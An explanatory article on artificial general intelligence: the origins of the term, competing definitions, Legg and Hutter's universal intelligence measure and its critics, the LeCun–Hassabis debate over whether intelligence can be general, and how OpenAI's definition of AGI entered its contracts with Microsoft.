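# Artificial general intelligence: its definitions, the claim that contextual reasoning will complete it, and the main objections

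## What "general" means in artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities range as widely as a person's. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess. Researchers and companies disagree about how wide an AGI's range must be, how well it must perform across that range, and whether it must have the abilities from the start or only be able to learn them. They therefore also disagree about whether AGI already exists. By some older definitions it arrived several years ago, as the journalist George Musser noted in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities.

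### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that self-copying factories and automated armies could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control, and he used the term for the machines that would run those factories and armies. He defined them as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a person in essentially any phase of industrial or military work. His examples range from organising a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not copy the brain or be "conscious".

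The phrase did not catch on until other people arrived at it independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative, since narrow AI is real too, and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence", as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

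The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using an alternative term, "strong AI", but it implied that everyone else's work was "weak", and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" also appealed because it recalled the g factor, the statistical variable that psychologists use to account for the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Even so, Goertzel cautioned that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will handle some kinds of problem better than others. Much of the later dispute about AGI concerns what this limit implies.

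The word also served a social purpose. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Goertzel described researchers who hid ambitions of this sort to protect their reputations. A workshop in Bethesda in 2006 and a first full conference in Memphis in 2008 brought them into the open. He kept the conferences neutral about method because he wanted to separate the goal from any one way of reaching it. That neutrality probably helped the term spread, but it also let people with incompatible theories of intelligence adopt the term without agreeing on what it meant.

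Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports two views of the term. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes it as an attempt to return to AI's original goal after years of single-task projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research when the term was coined, considered it "a pejorative". In her view, it split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time, although many of the "narrow" projects later helped to advance machine intelligence.

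### Turing's earlier standard

Long before anyone wrote about AGI, the best-known standard for a thinking machine was the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Turing offered the game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think because thinking was hard to define. The game is general in one sense, since the judge may raise any subject, but it tests only the ability to seem human in conversation.

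Language models have now done well at the imitation game. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran five-minute text conversations in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, according to a blog summary, *artificial general intelligence* (2026). The result did not end the argument about AGI. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, the organisation that grew up around Goertzel's conferences, concludes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. It lists the imitation game as one of many proposed tests, which also include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and taking a university degree.

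### Two questions that sort the definitions

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Definitions of AGI vary nearly as much. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose two questions that sort most of them. The first is whether the system must already do the tasks or must be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: everything computable (anything a computer could work out in principle), everything people can do, or only what is valuable.

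The examples below all appear in their paper. They come from Legg and Hutter; Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who score AI on ten human cognitive abilities; François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles; and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

| Which tasks | The system must already do them | The system must be able to learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything computable | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence: achieving goals across all computable environments | Hassabis, speaking of brains: able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data |
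| Everything people can do | Hendrycks and colleagues: the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Chollet: efficiency at acquiring new skills, with human-like generality as the aim |
| Only what is valuable | OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Goldfeder and colleagues' "superhuman adaptable intelligence": learning to exceed people at anything important |

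Some of these entries fit their boxes loosely. Legg and Hutter's measure is on the "do" side because it counts success, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment succeeds largely by learning about it. Goldfeder and colleagues propose their own notion as a replacement for AGI, and their use of "important" covers more than paid work, including useful things that people cannot do at all. Hassabis made his remark in an argument over whether human intelligence is general. He has described AGI itself as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do, which belongs in a different row and column.

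Even among definitions of the same type, small differences in wording can change the standard considerably. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares companies' definitions. Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, whereas Google DeepMind requires this for most cognitive tasks. Neither definition specifies which human to compare against. It could be the best person at each task, an average person or one picked at random, and a system might match one but not another.

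The range of tasks has also shrunk over the years. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI gradually lost their connection with the physical world as machines kept struggling to handle physical objects. The definitions narrowed to mastery of cognitive tasks, and then to whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. That last version leaves out the physical work in Gubrud's mine and in the coffee test usually attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, though it still includes planning that work on a computer.

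The range of tasks a system can handle is separate from how well it performs them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He holds that AGI came with language. Someone who requires expert performance across the whole range of tasks would disagree with him, even while accepting the same facts about those models.

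A definition of general intelligence based on learning has a natural measure, how quickly a system adapts to a new task, whereas one based on what a system can already do seems to require an ever-growing list of tests. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this a strong reason to prefer the learning definition. It is an advantage, but a smaller one than they suggest, because someone must still choose the new tasks and decide how new they are.

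### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who announces that AGI is here may be claiming that a particular definition of AGI is sound, that a particular system meets it, that present methods will lead to such a system, or all three.

Showing that a definition is sound takes an argument about what the word is for and whether the idea behind it is coherent, which no test score can provide. The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American, arguing that different problems need different abilities and that these can conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, the question of whether a model has reached AGI has no good answer, however capable the model is.

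In 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the two sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed on what GPT-4 did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. More experiments on GPT-4 would not have resolved the disagreement.

We can measure whether a system meets a definition of AGI if the definition comes first. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a One Useful Thing blog post about an Anthropic model, first defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. Its author then tries the model on a range of jobs and judges that it is "almost" there. A reader who rejects the definition can still learn something from this verdict. It is harder to learn from the statements that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and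 Greg Brockman of OpenAI made in September 2026 about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

The claim that present methods will lead to AGI is a forecast, so it could be true even if no existing system qualifies as AGI, and a good definition would not be enough to make it true. Forecasts still depend on how AGI is defined. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive reflects different ideas of what it is, although real empirical disputes remain.

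Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet and would learn better than people do from far less reading. This sounds like a finding about current models, but it also adds a condition to the definition of AGI. Someone who defines AGI only by economically valuable work has no reason to accept that condition.

### Performance, understanding and consciousness

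Nearly all the definitions above concern what a system does or can learn to do, not whether it has experiences. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view, which they trace to Searle, that a machine without subjective experience would only simulate intelligence, however well it scored. They set this view aside because it gives engineers nothing to test. That is a reason to leave consciousness out of a working definition, but it doesn't show that Searle was wrong. In ordinary talk, people still mix up intelligence and consciousness. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superhuman intelligence, or are asking whether the machine has a soul.

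Understanding is harder to set aside, because part of what people mean by it does show in behaviour. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels of AGI that grades what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. Mitchell's objection to popular tests is relevant to that choice. She told Scientific American that an AI may pass the bar exam by repeating material from its training. If so, its score doesn't imply that it can do related tasks, as a person with the same score probably could. To find out whether it can, a tester has to change the task and see whether the AI still succeeds. This more demanding test also measures performance, and it requires no view about inner experience.

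### How language models work

Most of the systems in these disputes are large language models or are built around one. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this using its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them.

Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the developers start with random weights and supply an enormous amount of text. The network predicts each next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the right token, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and about 0.1 for 0.9. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats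 this throughout the text.

The network learns a good deal of grammar and many facts without anyone entering them, because they improve its predictions. Agüera y Arcas bases his argument on this. He grants that predicting the next word is one narrow task, but says it demands wide knowledge of the world. Musser points out that human beings are a poor guide here, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

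After pre-training, a model can continue text but is not yet a useful assistant. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, or whole sequences of actions such as changes to a computer program, and each attempt receives a score. The score may reflect the preferences of people who compared answers or come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

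Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. A benchmark might contain several hundred mathematics problems and score a model by the share it solves. Fletcher and Khan caution that most benchmarks pose well-specified problems, whereas people often show intelligence when goals conflict and information is missing. A high score is good evidence of skill at tasks like those in the benchmark. How well it predicts performance on other tasks depends on how the designers chose the tasks and whether the training data included similar ones.

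Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged once it is in use, so its store of knowledge is frozen, as Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* puts it. A user can still add new material to the context window, the text and other input the model can take into account at once, and the model may do better at a task as a result. Researchers call this in-context learning, though no weights change. Whether it is learning in the sense that definitions like Chollet's require is an open question, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises the same doubt about fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of material) and retraining from scratch. Unless a definition states what learning involves, a system with broad enough pre-training could meet it with skills it already has.

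## LeCun against Hassabis on whether human intelligence is general

Late in 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk posted that he agreed with Hassabis.

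LeCun had made the same point in an earlier talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes. He called AGI "kind of a misnomer" for that reason and said his colleagues at Meta preferred the term "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

His main example on the podcast was chess. A strong player has to search a tree of possible moves and replies, and people have too little memory and are too slow to do this well. "We suck at it," he said. He also appealed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still struggle with things any cat can do. People rate calculus as the greater achievement because they find it hard, so their sense of what takes intelligence is unreliable.

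Hassabis conceded that any finite, practical system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he claimed that, in principle, a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that human brains and AI foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses) are both "approximate Turing Machines". He also thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

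### What universal intelligence measures

The term that Hassabis accused LeCun of misusing has an exact meaning, which comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The paper starts by informally defining intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses an action. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. The rewards define the goal, so nobody has to explain it to the agent in words.

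Legg and Hutter then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses actions in response to what has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
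- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

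Suppose there are just two environments, one with complexity 3 and weight 1/8, the other with complexity 10 and weight 1/1024. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/1024, or about 0.113. An agent with these rewards reversed scores 0.1/8 + 0.9/1024, or about 0.013. The first agent's score is more than eight times as high, although both have the same average reward. Complex environments can still matter collectively, since there can be many more of them. Together, 128 environments of complexity 10 have the same weight as one of complexity 3.

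The weights have to be unequal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that preferring simple explanations is part of what we mean by intelligence.

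The measure ranks some familiar systems plausibly. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, and chess has a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have paid off after each observation scores higher because it can learn simple patterns in many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that no computer can run exactly, scores highest. It considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

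Legg and Hutter didn't know where a person would come on this scale, but they suspected that a person might not score far above some machine learning algorithms. They noted that much of the brain processes information from the human senses and is therefore "quite specialized". If LeCun meant only that people lack universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter, who invented the term, had tentatively suggested the same thing eighteen years earlier. Legg went on to found DeepMind with Hassabis.

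### Two weaknesses in the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K. To be sure of having found the shortest program for something, you would have to rule out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and said they were offering a definition rather than a test. They suggested replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. Four years later, Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, still described the original as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value, but nobody can know whether it has reached it.

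The other, more serious weakness is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter considered this a minor issue. When you switch machines, you can add a translation program that lets the new one imitate the old, so K rises by at most the length of the translator, whatever you are measuring. But K is an exponent in the formula, so adding even a fixed number of bits can change a weight by a large factor. In the two-environment example, a change of seven bits in each direction would swap the complexities of 3 and 10. The agent that scored 0.013 would then score 0.113 and overtake the other.

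In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) took an arbitrary policy and constructed an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward after the first departure from it. They then chose weights that made this environment very likely. An agent that keeps following the policy can't learn whether departing from it would really end all reward, because its observations are the same either way. If AIXI starts from these weights, it will stick to even a foolish policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It can therefore score close to the minimum when measured with more ordinary weights. If the strange weights are used to measure performance instead, the foolish policy scores close to the maximum.

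Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their examples are contrived, and most reasonable choices of machine would probably still rank a simple learner above Deep Blue. But excluding the contrived cases on principle would require deciding which reference machine is the natural one, and Leike and Hutter saw no way to decide that yet. The choice of machine might well determine the result of a close comparison, such as one between a person and a language model.

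Some critics also object to the reason for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the formula needs another reason to count success in simple environments more heavily.

### The no free lunch theorem

Legg and Hutter's weights also protect their measure from an objection that Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues use against the broadest definitions of AGI. The no free lunch theorem implies that if you average equally over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other. For example, if three points, A, B and C, are each labeled "yes" or "no", there are eight possible labelings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C.

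| A | B | C | Learner that repeats B's label | Learner that guesses the opposite of B's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. Any other learner would also average 50%, the same as tossing a coin, because whatever labels it sees for A and B, exactly two of the eight functions fit them, and those two give C different labels.

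The result depends on treating all eight functions as equally likely. A modest assumption can favor one method over the other. For example, the points might lie in order along a line, with the label changing at most once, as it would if "yes" meant "warm enough to swim" and the water cooled steadily with depth. That rules out yes-no-yes and no-yes-no. Of the six remaining functions, the learner that repeats B's label is right on four and its rival on two.

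Real problems have structure of this kind, but almost none of the problems the theorem averages over do. With 1,000 points instead of three, there are 2^1000 possible functions. There are so few short programs that fewer than one function in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than a plain list of its 1,000 labels. The rest are practically noise, so a learner that fails on them has missed no pattern. Legg and Hutter replied briefly along these lines in 2007, noting that the theorem does not apply to their measure because they do not weight all environments equally. They allowed that some other theorem might limit what computable agents can achieve, but knew of none.

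Goldfeder and colleagues also draw a weaker conclusion from the theorem, that a learner can do well only by making assumptions about the problems it will face. This is correct, and Hassabis conceded much the same in his post. But an assumption can be very broad. The assumption that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones helps with physics, language and chess. We can't learn from the theorem how wide a range of useful problems one learner can cover. Researchers have to build learners and test them. The fact that the world has structure also doesn't prove that brains, or any particular AI, can find all of the structure that matters.

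The paper then restates the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each one approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. This is a different argument, and it assumes that work on one task doesn't help with another. But learning to read helps with law, medicine and cookery, and a person only has to learn it once. The paper notes that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure, although it can hurt when they compete for the same capacity, and how often each happens is an empirical question.

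### Brains as Turing machines

Hassabis argued that human intelligence is general because brains are approximately Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program. In one sense, a person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following the program's instructions one at a time.

By this standard, though, a laptop with enough added memory is also general, and no one would call it intelligent. Being able to run any program is also different from being able to find the right one, which is what learning requires. A machine could in principle learn any computable rule by trying every program until one fitted the data, but there are about 10^30 programs that are 100 bits long, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. The condition "given enough time" therefore leaves out most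 of what we mean by intelligence, which is the ability to find the right program in a practical amount of time.

Goldfeder and colleagues reply similarly. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete (able to run any program), but say it would make no difference if they were, because people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. They also reject the charge of confusion, saying that people are neither universal in Legg and Hutter's sense nor general in Hassabis's.

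They are right that limits on time and memory matter. Their point that people can solve only a sliver of all possible problems is weaker, because it counts all the patternless problems that no one could solve except by memorising the answers. A fairer count would include only problems that have some structure and some use. People can solve a much larger share of those, though nobody knows how large. Human blind spots are easier to demonstrate with specific examples than with a theorem. The paper mentions echolocation, which bats manage and people mostly do not, and statistical reasoning about many variables at once. Both are structured, useful abilities that people lack or exercise badly.

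### The case for specialisation

The paper, published in February 2026, is the fullest statement of LeCun's side. It separates two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can already do many different things, from planning a journey to picturing how an object would look from behind. The other is that people can train for almost any occupation, including medicine, plumbing and chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because both depend on defining generality by what people can do, which guarantees that people count as general.

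They answer the claim about training with the case of Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. Carlsen shows how far people can adapt to chess, yet programs that play much better than he does are no longer hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only in comparison with other people, not objectively.

The example shows that the best human performance can be far from the best possible. It is much weaker evidence about the range of things humans can do. Carlsen learned chess with a brain that can also learn languages and how to drive a car, while Deep Blue could learn neither. If a system had to be the best possible at everything it did to count as general, nothing would qualify, and we would still want a word for the difference between Carlsen and Deep Blue.

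Hassabis's answer, that people invented chess in the first place, also has a weakness, because people invent games that suit human minds, and those games are a biased sample of what there is to be good at. Aircraft and physics are better evidence of generality, because nobody designed air and matter to suit human minds. But the 747 took thousands of people, who used instruments, written records and the work of earlier generations, and a society with such help may be able to learn much more than one person's brain can.

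Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a goal that meets three criteria. It must be feasible, so nothing in theory can rule it out. It must be internally consistent, so anything called general must be general in a meaningful way. And it must be assessable, so there must be a clear way to measure progress. They find that every leading definition of AGI fails at least one of these. Legg and Hutter's fails on feasibility because no finite system can do well in all computable environments. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with a well-educated adult fails on consistency because, they say, human cognition is not general. OpenAI's "economically valuable work" fails on assessment because the list of tests keeps growing.

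Some of these verdicts are harsh. Universal intelligence is a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top of it. The word "general" can describe something limited, as it does in "general practitioner", a doctor who does not perform heart surgery. The charge of inconsistency assumes that the word has to mean "unlimited", as when the paper finds a contradiction in terms in Chollet's statement that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

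They propose replacing AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which covers every task people can do and any useful task people can't, and is measured by how fast a system learns those tasks. They expect such systems to need self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and world models, which let a system simulate the results of its actions before taking them. They leave the exact design open.

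SAI has trouble with the same three criteria. The authors leave "useful" undefined, and speed is hard to compare fairly, since a system that has already studied a hundred board games will pick up chess faster than one that has studied none. Chollet's measure is meant to correct for such head starts. Feasibility is a problem because the no free lunch theorem is about learning, and it rules out a system that learns every possible task quickly. SAI avoids this objection because it covers only useful tasks, which have structure. Anyone who says that people are general can avoid it in the same way, by saying that they mean general across the structured problems that the world presents.

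The paper's practical claim is that specialists outperform generalists, so the AI that works on proteins should not also be the one that folds laundry. It notes that an organism with traits for many habitats rarely has the ideal combination for any one of them, and that competition weeds out firms that do nothing well enough. Its example from AI is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic progress by focusing on one scientific problem. The paper also notes that planning becomes intractable in the worst case when a system must handle arbitrary goals and environments.

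With equal resources, a specialist should probably outperform a broad system at its own task if learning the other tasks wouldn't help. But the paper allows that a broad system might match the specialist if it contained specialised parts, as in models that send each input to a different subset of their parameters. The paper treats such models as evidence for specialisation, though a user who gives one system both jobs and gets both done well has, for most purposes, a general system. The remaining question about the slogan is whether one large system costs more to build and run than two small ones.

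### How much of the dispute is about words

LeCun and Hassabis agree on most of the facts. Both accept that finite systems must specialise and that even the best people play chess imperfectly. Both think people can learn a remarkable range of things, which the paper LeCun co-authored calls "incredible". They disagree mainly about whether "general" is a good word for that range.

Neither man uses his terms entirely consistently. Hassabis wrote on X that AI foundation models, like brains, are approximate Turing machines. If that were enough for general intelligence, such models would already have had it when he wrote. Yet the following month at Davos, he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). By AGI he must therefore mean more than the generality he defended on X, presumably competence that a system can show in a reasonable time. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's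 Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun describes intelligence as what you do when you don't know, meaning solving new problems without prior training. That ability isn't tied to any particular task, which is a large part of what other people mean when they call intelligence general.

A person can be broadly competent without being universal in either Legg and Hutter's sense or the Turing machine sense. The generality that matters to an employer or a teacher is the ability to learn most of the jobs and subjects people care about, within a few years and to a useful standard. That ability comes in degrees, and a machine could have it too, which LeCun's argument doesn't rule out. His argument does show that human abilities are an arbitrary endpoint for AI, since a machine might be weak at something every person can do and still be capable of things no person could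 learn.

Some of the disagreement is about substance rather than terminology. On the podcast, LeCun called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", while Legg said in the same month as Hassabis's post that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028. LeCun and DeepMind are closer on language models than those remarks suggest. According to Fortune, both LeCun and Hassabis said at Davos that today's models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

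Goldfeder and colleagues doubt these models partly because errors compound as a model generates text. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, the chance that all n steps are correct is (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate, that is about 37% after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model that checks its work and fixes mistakes can do much better, so the formula describes a risk for long tasks rather than a fixed limit.

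The claim about specialists can also be tested. Researchers could give a narrow system and a broad one the same amount of computing power and compare them on the narrow system's own task. If the broad system consistently did better because of what it had learned elsewhere, the case against generality would lose most of its practical force, even if people still disagreed about whether to call the system general.

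## OpenAI's economic definition and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Defining AGI by the work a machine can do avoids the argument over whether human abilities are general. From 2019 the Charter's wording also affected what Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside backer, could do with OpenAI's technology.

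The idea of defining machine intelligence by paid work is older than OpenAI. In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an "employment test". He wrote that a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to "perform the tasks for which humans get paid" (quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues). Nilsson suggested measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He hoped for general-purpose systems that people could teach, much as employers train recruits, rather than a separate program for each job. OpenAI's definition also judges systems by the work they can do, but it doesn't require that they be teachable.

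### Taking the definition apart

"Economically valuable work" presumably means work that someone would pay for, which leaves out much of what parents do for their children. It includes nursing and plumbing, because OpenAI made no exception for physical work. Other people often add that exception, as part of the shift towards computer work that Mitchell described. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering "cognitive tasks" done as well as a person or better. That version is much easier to meet, since the system needs no robot body and only has to match people.

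"Most" could refer to workers, hours or money. Suppose an economy has 60 care workers who earn $30,000 a year and 40 engineers who earn $100,000. The engineers earn 69% of the wages but make up only 40% of the workers, so a system that outperforms only them would be AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to workers.

Like the companies' definitions that Fletcher and Khan compared, OpenAI's does not specify which humans a system must outperform. It is also unclear whether those people may use AI. OpenAI did not explain whether "outperform" means doing the work better, faster or more cheaply. For example, a human translator may produce a better text than a machine but charge a hundred times as much, and many customers would choose the machine.

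"Highly autonomous" presumably rules out a system that needs someone to plan its work and check every step, but it must allow some supervision, since employees have managers too. RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, but emphasises measurable task performance rather than whether a system pursues goals by itself. RAND also separates what a system can do from whether anyone deploys it. A hospital might decline to use a capable system because of the law, the cost or its patients' distrust. In a survey of AI researchers that RAND cites, the median predicted date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for machines that outperform people at every task.

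The definition also uses the plural "systems", so a thousand specialised programs, one for bookkeeping and another for reading X-rays, might meet it by together outperforming people at most valuable work. LeCun could accept that and still deny that any of the programs was general. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI differently, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", a description that mentions neither work nor autonomy.

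### How the definition entered a contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. According to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner. The companies' contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The 36-page contract uses the Charter's definition but changes the plural to "a highly autonomous system", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

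VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms covered only technology that came before AGI, and that OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's most valuable rights by applying a definition with the gaps described above. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

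A 2023 agreement reportedly made that harder. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information described documents OpenAI had given to investors. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the Charter's wording, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

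The $100 billion figure seems to have come from the investors' terms, not from any theory of intelligence. OpenAI was then a "capped-profit" company, which limited what its backers could earn. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports from the Musk trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on its early investments. The two figures come from different documents, but both suggest that the negotiators were thinking mainly about when investors would get their money.

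### Why anyone would measure AGI by profit

Profit is a poor measure of generality. A company can earn $10 billion a year from one narrow product, such as a drug or a search engine, and reach $100 billion in ten years without the product becoming any more capable. A general system could lose money if rivals sold something similar at cost, it was expensive to run, or its owner gave it away.

A contract has a different purpose from a scientific definition, though. The parties need an event that both can recognise and that neither can easily bring about just to hurt the other. A large sum of money is easier to verify than "most economically valuable work", and a threshold equal to the investors' maximum return protects them from losing their rights before they have been paid. Accountants can establish what a system has earned, but the reported wording refers to its *ability* to earn $100 billion,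 which is a forecast that the two companies could have disagreed about in good faith.

### The expert panel and the changes of 2026

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less would also depend on the declaration, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that neither the panel's procedure nor the definition it would use was clear. A panel applying the Charter's wording would have had to decide what "most" meant and which humans to use for comparison.

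Both chief executives had played down the term in the months before they signed. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had dismissed companies' own claims to AGI milestones, according to The Decoder.

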